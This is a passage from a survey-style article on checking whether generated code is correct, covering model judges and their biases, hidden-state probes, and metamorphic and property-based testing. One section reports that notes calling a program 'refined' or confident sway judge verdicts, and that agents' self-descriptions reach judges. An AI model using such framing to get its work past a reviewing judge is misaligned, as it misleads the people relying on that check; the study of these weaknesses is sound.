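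Changing one symbol in a correct program usually puts an unlikely token in a familiar place, which lowers the program's probability. A model's own mistake causes no such drop, because it is made of tokens to which the model gave a high probability. CodeLlama 7B's preference for the faulty list program is an example. HumanEval's solutions have also been public since 2021, so a model may favour the original program because that text was in its training data, without detecting the fault in the changed version.

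These judges' failure on mutants is harder to reconcile with the 99% of faulty programs that Farrag's judges caught. The faults, models and prompts all differed. The two results show at least that planted faults aren't always easy for a judge to catch, so the kind of fault can't fully explain the gap.

Project size matters because the judge has to find the relevant code before it can reason about it. When Ugare and Chandra gave the judge the full text of the changed files, accuracy rose by only 1.5 to 2 points. Letting it explore the project with an ordinary prompt added little more, and nothing for Claude Opus 4.5. The large gain came when the template made it trace each test, so access to the code is not enough if the judge doesn't trace how it runs. In most of the remaining errors, the judge assumed what a function did without tracing it, guessed an outside library's behaviour from a function's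 name, or noticed a difference and wrongly dismissed it.

The information given to the judge may matter even more. Given the reference patch alongside the candidate, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 86% in a single call, without opening any other file. The reference largely settles what the issue requires, which a judge would otherwise have to guess from the issue and the candidate patch.

Finally, some of the patches that judges wrongly accept may be correct patches that failed an unfair test. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct patches and 10% of wrong ones. It would appear to accept 50% of wrong patches only if half of the patches that failed the tests were correct. That share is high, but possible for a strong coding agent that fails few issues. Label errors probably explain part of the gap on patches, as they explained much of the false rejection on short programs.

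None of these experiments varied one factor at a time with current judges, so they can't show how much each factor contributes. A cautious user should expect a judge to do best on a short, self-contained function with a clear request, and much worse on a patch whose correctness depends on code or requirements the judge wasn't given.

### What sways a verdict

A judge's verdict can also depend on things that have nothing to do with whether the code is right. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, took the pairs from CodeJudgeBench and added a short note about each program to the prompt, without changing the code. The table gives the accuracy of one judge, Qwen3-4B, in choosing the correct program. The note in the left column always described the program that came first:

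| Note about the first program | Accuracy when the first is correct | Accuracy when the second is correct |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| A refined revision of the other | 76.7% | 65.5% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 76.4% | 66.9% |
| Extended, highly detailed response | 57.6% | 80.2% |
| Written by the judge's own model family | 67.4% | 73.9% |

Calling a program "refined" made the judge choose it more often, whether or not it was correct, and the effect was larger on hard cases. When the judge chose between two repairs of a faulty program in the hard group, calling the correct repair "refined" raised accuracy from 43.0% to 61.6%, and calling the wrong one "refined" lowered it from 54.5% to 36.7%. Calling a program long and detailed made the judge less likely to choose it, although many people expect judges to favour length.

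Qwen3-4B is a very small model and gave a verdict in the required form only about 44% of the time, so its exact figures don't carry over to stronger judges. But such notes also affected a GPT judge, whose accuracy in choosing between generated tests fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when a note mentioned rich formatting and trivia. This matters in practice because coding agents routinely describe their own work confidently, and some systems pass that description to the judge.

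The order of the programs matters even without a note, as the first row shows. Jiang and colleagues found differences of up to 14 points between the two orders, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the least affected. Running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results keeps the order from favouring one program, but it takes twice as many runs and doesn't make the judge better at telling the programs apart.

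Edits that don't affect what code does can also change a judge's verdict. According to Zhao and colleagues, *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that adding redundant code can lead to wrong verdicts. In CodeJudgeBench, removing comments lowered the average accuracy of twelve judges only slightly, from 70.3% to 69.3%.

The evidence that judges favour their own output is weaker. In the table, the label "own model family" made little difference. In CodeJudgeBench, twelve judges were on average 17.4 points less accurate on pairs of programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro than on pairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini's own accuracy fell by almost the same amount, 17.6 points, because its wrong programs were harder to tell from its correct ones, not because it was blind to its own mistakes.

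A model can even change its verdict when the prompt stays the same. Farrag happened to collect two answers to each of 3,341 requests, and the verdict changed in 2.6% of them. Rejections of programs that the audited labels count as correct changed more often, with 28 of 167 (17%) becoming acceptances the second time. Asking again would therefore remove some false alarms, but most would remain.

### What running the code adds

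If the program is run, the judge doesn't have to work out its output by reading, but the benefit can be small. Farrag showed the judges what each program returned for the examples in the request, and whether this matched the expected result. On the audited labels, false rejection fell by 1.5 percentage points and false acceptance by 0.5. After the further corrections to the labels, false rejection fell by only 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. The judges already caught 99% of the faulty programs, which left little room for improvement, and a request usually contains only a few simple examples.

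Results from better tests can help much more. Farrag cites an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which six judges reviewed patches written by a coding agent. Five of them rejected fewer acceptable patches when they saw the official test results, and two then judged every patch correctly. These gains are an upper limit, because official tests rarely exist for a new feature. Farrag also cites a study by Zhan and colleagues in which simply telling two judges that all tests had passed made no significant difference.

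A judge that is allowed to run code may still not run the program it is judging. In a smaller experiment, Farrag gave 300 HumanEval programs to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra. Codex accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 (18.2%) that the audited labels count as correct. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews. In 168 of those, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. This can show that the fix works, but not that the original program was wrong.

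A more useful approach is to run both the original program and the judge's proposed fix. Jin and Chen designed a filter that runs them on the same inputs and overturns the judge's rejection if both return the same results throughout, or if the fix fails where the original works. In Farrag's replication, the filter overturned 62 of 195 rejections of Python programs whose audited labels were "correct". The false rejection rate fell from 12.5% to 8.6%, while the false acceptance rate rose from 0.8% to 1.2%.

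In 82 of the 195 cases, the original and the fix returned different results for some input. Farrag checked these inputs against the written requests and found that 64 were allowed. The request supported the fix's result in 57 of those cases and the original's in 2. In the 57 cases, running both versions had therefore produced an input on which the supposedly correct original was wrong.

If a judge rejects code by giving an input on which it says the code fails, a person can check that input without trusting the judge. An acceptance comes with no comparable evidence, so anyone relying on it needs to know how often this judge is wrong on similar code, or to have some other sign that the verdict is reliable, such as the model's internal signals.

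## Can a model's internal activations warn that its code is wrong?

A model judge answers in a few words, which leave out most of what the model computed while it processed the code. A probe instead uses the model's hidden states to estimate whether the code is correct. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token.

### How a probe works

Researchers usually label the programs by running each task's tests and record the hidden state at one layer and one token. They often use the last token because its hidden state can depend on all the text before it. They then fit a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number in the hidden state.

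The logistic regression turns a hidden state *h* into an estimated chance that the program is correct:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and *w* · *h* means multiplying each number in *h* by its weight and adding the results. Researchers usually choose the layer by trying several and keeping the one that works best on a separate set of labelled tasks.

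A simpler method averages the hidden states of the correct programs, averages those of the wrong ones, and subtracts:

*v* = mean(*h* of correct programs) − mean(*h* of wrong programs)

The result is a direction that points from the typical wrong program to the typical correct one. A new program's score is how far its hidden state lies along that direction:

*s* = (*h* · *v*) / |*v*|

where |*v*| is the length of *v*. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with an average of (4, 5) for correct programs and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then *v* is (3, 4), which has length 5. The two averages score 6.4 and 1.4. A new program at (2, 6) scores (6 + 24)/5 = 6, so it resembles the correct programs, while one at (4, 1) scores 3.2.

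Principal component analysis (PCA) finds a different direction, using pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one wrong. It subtracts one hidden state from the other in each pair, then finds the direction along which these differences vary most. The labels determine which end means "correct". This works if correctness causes most of the variation, but if the programs in a pair mostly differ in length or formatting, PCA will find that difference instead. The weakness of the difference of means is that it includes everything that differs on average between correct and wrong programs, even if it is unrelated to correctness.

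A probe is worth using only if it outperforms a much simpler method, which is to show the model the task and the program, ask whether the program is correct, and measure the probability of the answer "Yes". This method requires no labelled programs or hidden states.

### Choosing one program out of four

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues tested a PCA direction on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each task from HumanEval or BigCodeBench, they compared the benchmark's own solution with three failed attempts by other language models, and counted how often the direction scored the solution highest. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The direction succeeded 41% to 63% of the time when fitted on the data that worked best for each model and benchmark. Asking the model whether the code was correct, and using its probability of "True" as the score, succeeded 7% to 41% of the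 time.

Ranking programs by the average log-probability of their tokens chose the correct one only 5% to 6% of the time on BigCodeBench, far worse than guessing. This is probably because people wrote the correct program and language models wrote the three wrong ones, and a language model tends to give higher probabilities to text by other language models. Authorship is a problem for the main result too. The pairs used to fit the direction also contained a correct program written by a person and a wrong one written by a model, so the direction could partly reflect who wrote a program rather than whether it is correct.

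A second experiment removed this clue. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the direction was used to choose among them. On BigCodeBench, the direction fitted to that benchmark did slightly worse than random choice for all four models, by three to eight tasks out of 367. These tasks were very hard for such small models, so few of the programs were correct. Directions fitted to other data sometimes did a little better than random, but only a few of the study's ranking comparisons were statistically significant.

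On HumanEval, using a direction fitted on that benchmark to choose among ten attempts raised Qwen2.5-Coder's success rate from 64.5% for a random choice to 85.1%, but lowered OpenCoder's from 76.9% to 63.6%. Qwen2.5-Coder also reached 85.1% with a single attempt and less random sampling, so choosing among ten attempts with the direction did no better.

### 576 ways to find a direction

In August 2026, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues tested how much these results depend on the method, the tokens, the wording of the prompts, the fitting data, the benchmark and the model. None of the 576 configurations they tried was best everywhere. The difference of means generally beat PCA on both benchmarks, but no other choice had a consistent effect on both.

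Whether the last token or an average over the whole program worked better depended on the benchmark. Both were tested using a difference of means, plain prompts and fitting data from the same benchmark. On BigCodeBench, averaging the hidden states over the whole program found the correct program 71% to 77% of the time, against 48% to 54% for the last token alone. On HumanEval, the last token did better, at 65% to 75% against 50% to 64% for the average.

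The fitting data mattered even more on BigCodeBench. Averaged over all the other choices, the success rate was 52% for directions fitted to BigCodeBench itself, 35% for those fitted to a set of beginner's tasks, and 22% (no better than guessing) for those fitted to a small set of tasks generated by a language model.

The researchers suspected that incidental differences between the programs were obscuring the signal, so they paired each correct solution with a mutant that differed only in the fault. Directions fitted to these pairs distinguished the solution from the mutant in 83.3% of held-out BigCodeBench pairs. But when the researchers used them to choose among the four original programs, the choice was right only 19.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for directions fitted to ordinary pairs. On HumanEval the drop was smaller, from 52.8% to 47.6%.

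Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues explain this by saying that being able to spot damage in a copy of a solution doesn't help much in comparing independent programs. A mutant is a damaged copy, while a model's failed attempt is written independently and can differ in every line. The results also fit a less favourable explanation, that ordinary pairs work better because the direction can then track whether a human wrote the code. Adding mutants that a language model had rewritten in its own way made no difference, which counts against this second explanation, although a rewritten mutant still keeps much of the original solution.

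A probe can use several layers and tokens if no single one is reliable. Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025) introduced AutoProbe in *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*. It takes hidden states from several layers at the first and last tokens of both the whole answer and the code within it. It learns a weight for each hidden state together with the classifier that combines them.

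In one example, three models had to write a program that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares. All three wrote nearly the same program, which checks for a sum of two squares instead. An older probe, which reads only the last token at the last layer, flagged one program as wrong, and AutoProbe flagged all three.

AutoProbe was much less accurate than a model judge on short programs. When Vu and colleagues trained it on one benchmark and tested it on another, it classified 63% to 71% of programs correctly, while OpenAI's o4-mini got 91% to 97% by reading the code. On code from larger projects, AutoProbe's accuracy was 76% to 87%, but flagging every program as wrong would have been about as accurate, because 75% to 88% of those programs were wrong, depending on the model that wrote them.

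### Six predictors in new languages and on new tasks

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) reports the broadest comparison so far. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to fit a check and the cases it is later used on, such as a new programming language. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, each wrote ten programs per problem for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and for BigCodeBench. For some LiveCodeBench problems, they wrote programs in C++ and Java as well as Python. Each model then judged its own programs by answering Yes or No without any reasoning.

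The researchers tried to predict whether the program was correct and whether the model's verdict on it was correct. When a model rejects an incorrect program, its verdict is correct but the program isn't. If it gives "Yes" a probability of 10% and "No" 90%, the program's score is 0.1, but the model's confidence in its verdict is 0.9.

They compared six predictors:

- Confidence is the probability of "Yes" or, for the second question, the probability of the verdict the model gave.
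- The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state just before the answer.
- The PCA direction is the method that Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues used.
- The value probe is a logistic regression on only six numbers computed from the hidden state. A training procedure picks these six so that copying them from one run of the model into another carries the verdict over too.
- Counterfactual simulation copies the same six numbers into 16 other runs and measures how strongly those runs adopt the verdict.
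- EigenScore compares the hidden states of several programs for one problem. It gives a score to the problem instead of to each program, so it isn't in the table.

The table shows the AUROC on new problems, first in the language used for fitting and then in a different one:

| Model | Predictor | Program correct: same language | New language | Verdict correct: same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
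| Qwen3-Coder | Confidence | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| | Probe | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| | PCA direction | 0.81 | 0.80 | – | – |
| | Value probe | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| | Counterfactual simulation | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss | Confidence | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| | Probe | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| | PCA direction | 0.76 | 0.67 | – | – |
| | Value probe | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
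| | Counterfactual simulation | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The probe predicts program correctness much better than confidence does in the language used for fitting, but most of that lead disappears in a new language. Confidence predicts about as well there as before because almost nothing in it is fitted. For Qwen3-Coder, the probe's lead over confidence in the new language isn't statistically significant, although the other three fitted predictors keep a lead of about 0.05. For gpt-oss, none of the fitted predictors is significantly better than reading the probability of "Yes".

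Confidence is a poor guide to whether a verdict is right, and for gpt-oss it is close to chance. Hidden states predict this better, even in a new language. For Qwen3-Coder, the value probe beat the best simpler method by about 0.04 on average, but it had no such advantage for gpt-oss.

Changing the benchmark hurt predictions of verdicts more than predictions of program correctness. The verdict probe for gpt-oss had an AUROC of 0.83 on LiveCodeBench and 0.48 on BigCodeBench, slightly worse than guessing. All three fitted verdict predictors for Qwen3-Coder dropped from about 0.7 to between 0.45 and 0.49. Correctness predictors fitted to LiveCodeBench reached 0.58 to 0.66 on BigCodeBench, not much below the 0.59 to 0.69 of those fitted to BigCodeBench itself, but none of these scores is high.

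### Recognising hard problems

A high AUROC across many problems can come just from recognising the hard ones, as a small example shows. Suppose a model writes ten programs for each of two problems, and a probe gives the same score to every program for the same problem:

| Problem | Correct programs | Wrong programs | Score of every program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 1 | 9 | 0.2 |

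The 10 correct and 10 wrong programs make 100 pairs of one correct and one wrong program. In 81 pairs, the correct program is for the easy problem and the wrong one is for the hard problem, so the correct program scores higher. In 18 pairs, both programs are for the same problem, so they tie and the pair counts as half. In the last pair, the only correct program for the hard problem scores lower than the only wrong program for the easy problem. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90.

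This score can't help a user choose which of the ten programs for the hard problem to keep, because all ten have a score of 0.2. An AUROC computed only from pairs within the same problem is 0.5, the same as guessing.

Campos and colleagues also computed this within-problem AUROC. In a new language, it was only 0.58 to 0.64 across all predictors and both models, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 when they pooled all the problems. For Qwen3-Coder, the best within-problem predictor was plain confidence, at 0.63. The fitted predictors did clearly better only for gpt-oss in the language used for fitting, where they reached 0.69 to 0.78, but they lost this advantage in a new language.

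The researchers also fitted a probe to the hidden state at the end of the problem description, before the model had written any code. For Qwen3-Coder, this probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.89, the same as a probe that used the hidden state after both the problem and the program. For gpt-oss, the problem-only probe reached 0.72 and the other reached 0.85, so its hidden states held some information about the program itself.

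Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, found much the same with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. On 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, a probe, again used before the model wrote any code, predicted with an AUROC of 0.88 whether its first attempt would be correct. Prompt length, which tends to increase with task difficulty, gave an AUROC of only 0.66 on its own, and the probe still reached 0.84 after an adjustment for length.

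Pooled figures for coding agents need the same caution. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 runs of an agent on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, using two open models. They ran the tests after every edit and fitted probes to predict whether the current code passed, with an AUROC of up to 0.83. Probes fitted to one benchmark and used on the other had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.78 for predicting full success or a fall in the number of failing tests. For one of the models, probes could also predict the results of edits the agent hadn't made yet, but the AUROC on SWE-bench Verified fell to about 0.55 at 25 steps ahead.

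Two clues besides task difficulty could also raise these figures. The code always fails the benchmark's tests before the agent's first edit, so a probe can score better just by detecting whether the agent has changed anything. The agent also runs tests as it works, and the hidden state is computed from text that includes their output. A probe that picks up these results can predict correctness but adds little information beyond what is already in the log.

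### Correctness or the model's own belief

If a model misreads a request, its hidden states may reflect the misreading. A probe might then detect whether the model would label the program correct, rather than whether the program is correct. The two usually agree, but they differ when the model would label a wrong program correct, which is when a warning is most useful.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested whether directions in a model's activations follow the correctness of an answer or the model's own judgement of it. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about films, then judged their own answers. Lu looked at the answers that the models confidently misjudged, either rejecting a right one or endorsing a wrong one. Directions fitted to correctness labels in one subject and used in the other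 ranked the wrong answers higher in all eight comparisons, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87, whereas a direction that follows correctness should rank the right answers higher.

The experiment didn't include code, and it deliberately selected unusual cases. If the same holds for code, a model that has confidently settled on counting positions from 1 would produce a hidden state for the faulty list program that the probe classifies as correct. Campos and colleagues found that hidden states could partly predict which of the model's verdicts were wrong, which suggests that they contain information beyond the verdict itself. However, most of this predictive ability in a new language came from identifying problems that the model judges badly, and the within-problem AUROC was only about 0.62 for Qwen3-Coder.

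A signal that helps detect wrong code may not help a model write better code. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) studied six diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly filling in partly masked text. Probes could distinguish passing from failing code, but not consistently better than the models' own confidence could. Adding the direction associated with correct code to the hidden states during generation didn't reliably improve the code, while adding the opposite direction made it worse.

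### Deciding which programs to check

Probes need access to a model's hidden states, which closed models don't provide. One workaround is to feed the closed model's code to an open model and read the hidden states there, as Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues did with failed programs by GPT-4o. But the open model's hidden states are unlikely to reveal as much about which problems are hard for the closed model, and the difficulty of a problem for the model that wrote the code seems to be the strongest part of the signal.

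A probe fitted to one model may not work on another. When Vu and colleagues fitted AutoProbe to two other models and tested it on Code Llama, its F1 score, a measure of classification on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.77 to 0.52. Someone who switches models will therefore probably need to collect labelled programs and fit the probe again.

A probe can also learn to miss the bugs missed by the tests that supplied its labels. For example, if no test uses a negative number, it can learn to classify the Java program that skips negative odd numbers as correct.

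Even an accurate warning is hard to act on, because a risk score doesn't include an input on which the program fails. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tests whether probes fitted to the hidden states of each line can locate a fault. A flagged line would give a programmer somewhere to start, but it wouldn't prove that the code is wrong.

The best use for these signals is to decide which programs to check more carefully, which Campos and colleagues call "triage rather than selection". Suppose there is time to check only 10 of the 20 programs in the invented example. The 10 with the lowest scores include 9 of the 10 wrong programs, whereas 10 picked at random would include 5 on average. Scoring also takes little compute, since AutoProbe needs less than a thousandth of a second per program once the hidden states are available, while letting gpt-oss reason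 before its verdict typically took about 1,100 extra tokens.

The tenth wrong program, the one for the easy problem, would go unchecked. A low risk score is therefore a reason to check a program later or less thoroughly, but not to skip the check if a failure would be serious. Anyone sorting programs this way should start with the probability of "Yes", and use a probe only if it does better on programs like the ones they need to check.

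## What can metamorphic relations reveal when the right answer is unknown?

Unlike a probe, a metamorphic relation can give a programmer an input on which the program fails, even if nobody knows the right output. The sine function is a standard example, because sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x. A program that returns 0.96 for x = 1.3 and 0.91 for x = π − 1.3 must be wrong for at least one of these inputs.

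Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, traces metamorphic testing, which changes an input and compares the outputs, to a 1998 report by T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu. One relation can check millions of inputs, while ordinary tests need an expected result for each one.

The table applies three relations to the list task, starting from [5, 8, 7, 1]. The last column is for a program that counts positions correctly but starts its total at 5 instead of 0:

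| Change to the list | Sum must | Counts from 0 (correct) | Counts from 1 | Starts its total at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the values at positions 0 and 2 | stay the same | 12 → 12 | 1 → 1 | 17 → 17 |
| Change 8 to 9 at position 1 | stay the same | 12 → 12 | 1 → 10 (fails) | 17 → 17 |
| Change 5 to 7 at position 0 | rise by 2 | 12 → 14 | 1 → 1 (fails) | 17 → 19 |

The program that counts from 1 ignores positions 0 and 2, so swapping their values never changes its output, and it would pass this test on every list. Changing the value at position 1 exposes the fault. A relation can reveal only faults that break it, so a tester whose tests all pass may need a different relation rather than more inputs.

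The program that starts at 5 satisfies all three relations, because they restrict only how the output changes when the input changes. One ordinary test, such as checking that [0] gives 0, would catch the error.

A tester using metamorphic relations doesn't have to calculate the answer, but still has to read the request correctly. Someone who counts list positions from 1 would expect that changing the first value won't affect the result. If that person changes the 5 to a 7, the correct program returns 12 and then 14, so it fails the test, while the faulty program returns 1 both times and passes.

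### Properties and random inputs

A metamorphic relation is one kind of property, which is a statement that must be true for every allowed input. Property-based testing checks properties on many random inputs. As Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, explain, each test needs a generator, which produces allowed inputs, and an oracle, which checks the property on each one. This test uses Hypothesis, a Python library for the purpose, to check that the value at position 1 doesn't matter:

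```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers(), min_size=2), st.integers())
def test_position_1_is_irrelevant(values, new_value):
    changed = values.copy()
    changed[1] = new_value
    assert total(changed) == total(values)
```

Hypothesis draws 100 examples by default. If odd and even numbers are equally common, the program that counts from 1 fails on about three examples in four, so it will almost certainly fail at least one of the 100. After a failure, Hypothesis looks for a simpler failing example. It might find [0, 0] and [0, 1], for which the faulty program returns 0 and 1. A person can check such a small pair against the request in a few seconds.

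Many properties concern a single output instead of a pair. Every correct program satisfies such a property, but many wrong ones can too. For example, the output of a sorting program must be in order. Naziri and colleagues point out that a program that loses some items can still satisfy this property, so the tester also has to check that the output contains the same items as the input.

### Alarms that follow from a theorem

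If a relation must hold for every correct program, code that violates it must be wrong under the stated assumptions. It is difficult to know that a relation must hold, but *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) proves this for one type of generated code.

An optimisation model describes a decision in mathematical form. It has quantities to choose, constraints on those quantities, and a total to minimise or maximise, such as cost or profit. A program called a solver then finds the best choice. Language models can write optimisation models from a description in ordinary language, but a wrong model often runs normally and returns a plausible optimum, and nobody knows the correct optimum in advance.

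Li and Hai use the fact that the description gives each number a role. "At most 200" is a capacity, "at least 50" is a requirement, and "$10 per trip" is a cost. These roles determine how the optimum can respond when a number changes:

- Raising a capacity can't make the optimum worse. Every plan that was possible before is still possible, so the best plan is at least as good as the old one.
- If every activity costs something and all requirements drop to zero, the lowest cost must be exactly zero, because doing nothing is now allowed.
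- Exchanging all the data of two interchangeable items can't change the optimum. Suppose a delivery needs one trip, by either van A for $4 or van B for $6. If A costs $6 and B costs $4, the cheapest trip still costs $4.

In one of Li and Hai's cases, a bakery chain must choose which depots to open and how to supply four stores at the lowest cost. The right answer is $2,760. Li and Hai swapped one depot's capacity, 190 crates, with one store's requirement, 110 crates, in a correct model. The optimum rose to $3,780, which looks no less plausible. But raising the supposed capacity made the problem impossible to solve, and raising the supposed requirement made the plan cheaper. Both results violate a relation, and the failed tests identified the two swapped numbers.

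### How many errors the tests catch

Li and Hai's tests flagged none of 326 correct models from NL4OPT, a benchmark of optimisation word problems. This result follows from the proofs, so the experiment mainly checked the testing software for mistakes.

They compared their tests with their own version of the detector in ReLoop, an earlier tool. The detector multiplies a capacity by 0.001 and flags the model if the optimum changes by less than 5%, on the assumption that so small a change means a constraint is missing. It flagged 54.9% of the same correct models. The assumption fails whenever a resource is plentiful. If a workshop has 5,000 screws and needs three, cutting the supply to five doesn't change the optimum. Li and Hai prove that no choice of threshold fixes this, because any threshold above zero flags some correct models and a threshold of zero never flags anything.

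To measure detection, they planted 11 types of error in the correct models. The tests caught 56.1% of the errors in five core types: a reversed constraint, a missing constraint, two swapped limits, a missing term in the total, and minimising instead of maximising, or the reverse. By their figures, the threshold detector caught about 74% of the same errors.

Li and Hai's tests catch fewer errors than the threshold detector, but passing them is stronger evidence that a model is correct. In the formula for belief after a pass, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.44 for their tests, so a pass multiplies the odds that a model is correct by about 2.3. For the threshold detector, *a* is 0.45 and *b* is 0.26, so a pass multiplies those odds by about 1.7. Neither pass is strong evidence that a model is correct.

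The tests also caught 40.4% of the planted errors that left the optimum unchanged. Comparing the optimum with a known right answer would have missed all of these errors.

Some tests are valid only under certain conditions. One sets a capacity to zero and checks that the problem becomes impossible to solve, which isn't true of every capacity. The tool first confirms that it is true in the benchmark's own correct model. If the generated model can then still be solved at zero, its capacity constraint is missing or wrong. For five types of error whose tests depend on such conditions, the tests caught 70.0% of cases when the tool could confirm the condition, including all 270 missing constraints, and 23.5% when it couldn't.

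A person with a new problem has no correct model to consult, so the tool must read the constraints from the generated model. Because it can't read a constraint that the model omits, detection of missing constraints falls to zero. Going by the published table, detection for the five core types together falls from 56.1% to about 29%.

### Errors that no such test can detect

Like ordinary tests, metamorphic tests can't distinguish a wrong model from a correct one if both give the same results on every input tried. Li and Hai use this limit to prove that their tests can't detect certain errors.

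Metamorphic tests can't detect an extra constraint that never rules out the best plan on any input tested. Suppose a generated model includes a made-up rule that a depot can't ship more than 10,000 crates, and no test needs more than 300. If demand later grows past the limit, the rule will silently make the plan worse. In the experiment, the tests caught none of the 326 models with such a constraint. Testing larger demands could expose this rule, but one with a higher limit could still go undetected.

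Unit errors can also escape. Suppose the model multiplies van A's cost by 10, perhaps because of a currency mix-up, so it compares $40 with $6 and returns $6 instead of $4. Raising A's cost still never makes the plan cheaper, and a cost of zero is still zero. Li and Hai prove that, without a correct model to consult, tests that change only one number miss every error of this form. The exchange test can catch it, because with the two costs exchanged the model compares $60 with $4 and returns $4, and the exchange shouldn't have changed the optimum.

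This works only if the affected item has an interchangeable partner. When Li and Hai multiplied a single number by 10, the tests caught 38.8% of the errors, nearly all of them through exchange.

If the model multiplies every cost by 10, the exchange test passes too, because the optimum is $40 before and after. Li and Hai consider this error harmless because the best plan stays the same. That is true for someone who only needs the plan, but someone who needs the budget gets a figure ten times too high.

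The tests also missed an ordinary mistake in the bakery model. When Li and Hai deleted the constraint that ties one depot's shipments to its capacity and to whether it is open, the optimum fell to $2,150.

### What happens when a role is misread

A theorem about capacities applies only to numbers that are capacities. In practice, a language model reads the description and assigns each number a role, and when it assigns one wrongly, a correct model can fail a test.

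Li and Hai measured this with optimisation models written by Qwen2.5-7B, a small and dated language model that also assigned the roles. On NL4OPT, 562 of its models had the right optimal value, and the tests flagged 155 of these. A language model examined each flag first, and then people checked the important and uncertain cases along with a sample of the rest:

| What was behind the flag | Flags |
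|---|---|
| The model used a number in the wrong role, as the test reported | 5 (3.2%) |
| A role or label was misread, but the model also had a different structural defect | 31 (20.0%) |
| A role or label was misread, and the model was faithful to the description | 119 (76.8%) |

So only 23.2% of these flags were on models with real structural defects, and most of those models had a different defect from the one the test reported. In a typical misreading, the language model labelled an amount per unit as a capacity or a requirement. In others, it counted a cost that belonged in a budget constraint as part of the total to minimise, or gave separate labels to things that the optimisation model treated as one.

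The 23.2% comes from a group that excludes every model with a wrong optimum, so it doesn't apply to all flags. Across all the NL4OPT models, 62.7% of flags were on models with a wrong optimum. Li and Hai raised this to 92.0% by skipping a test whenever the generated model used a number in a place that contradicted the number's assigned role. The tests then caught 15.9% of the models with a wrong optimum, down from 27.6%.

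A more capable model judge, DeepSeek-V4-flash, caught 96.5% of the wrong optimization models across four benchmarks, but it also flagged 35.6% of the models with the right optimum. Li and Hai's tests, without the skipping rule, flagged 16.1% of the models with the right optimum. A failed test also shows which number and relation were involved, so a reviewer can check whether the number was given the right role.

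### Relations written by a language model

Most software has no body of theorems to supply relations, so somebody has to propose them. A language model can do this quickly, but its proposals may be false. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the shortage of relations may be replaced by a "validity bottleneck", where the hard part is deciding which relations are true.

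In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this problem in fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and usually reports only crashes. Of the 1,068 fuzzing programs they inspected in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software, 81.1% didn't check whether the library under test returned the right results.

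The tool MetaFOE had three language models propose relations for ten libraries and add them to existing fuzzing programs. The models proposed 3,475 relations. After removing duplicates, two of the researchers accepted 77.3% of the original 3,475 as usable. The models used these to write 12,351 new fuzzing programs, of which 10,607 compiled.

MetaFOE then discarded about 4,300 programs because they crashed too often, in most cases on more than 0.01% of runs. Qian and colleagues treat such frequent crashes as a sign of false alarms. This is reasonable for a mature library, where a fault that affects one input in a thousand would probably have been found long ago. In newly generated code such faults are common, so the same rule would discard some of the most useful tests.

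One relation that survived all this filtering, and that the researchers had accepted, was wrong. It was that adding spaces, tabs or blank lines to the end of a document in YAML, a text format that programs often use for settings, must not change what the document means. YAML allows blocks of literal text, and if a document ends in the middle of one, the added whitespace becomes part of the text. Three hours of fuzzing with this relation produced 141 crashes, all from the same failed comparison, even though the library was handling the whitespace correctly.

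Qian and colleagues explained the problem to ChatGPT, which restricted the relation to documents that end with a line break. The next three hours produced 162 crashes, which were also false alarms, caused by inputs with a different pattern. One false assumption can produce hundreds of violations, so their number is a poor guide to whether a program is wrong. The tests that Qian and colleagues kept triggered 1,528 distinct crashes across the ten libraries, of which 1,466 were failed comparisons, and they warn that such crashes need further diagnosis.

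### Checking relations against a trusted program

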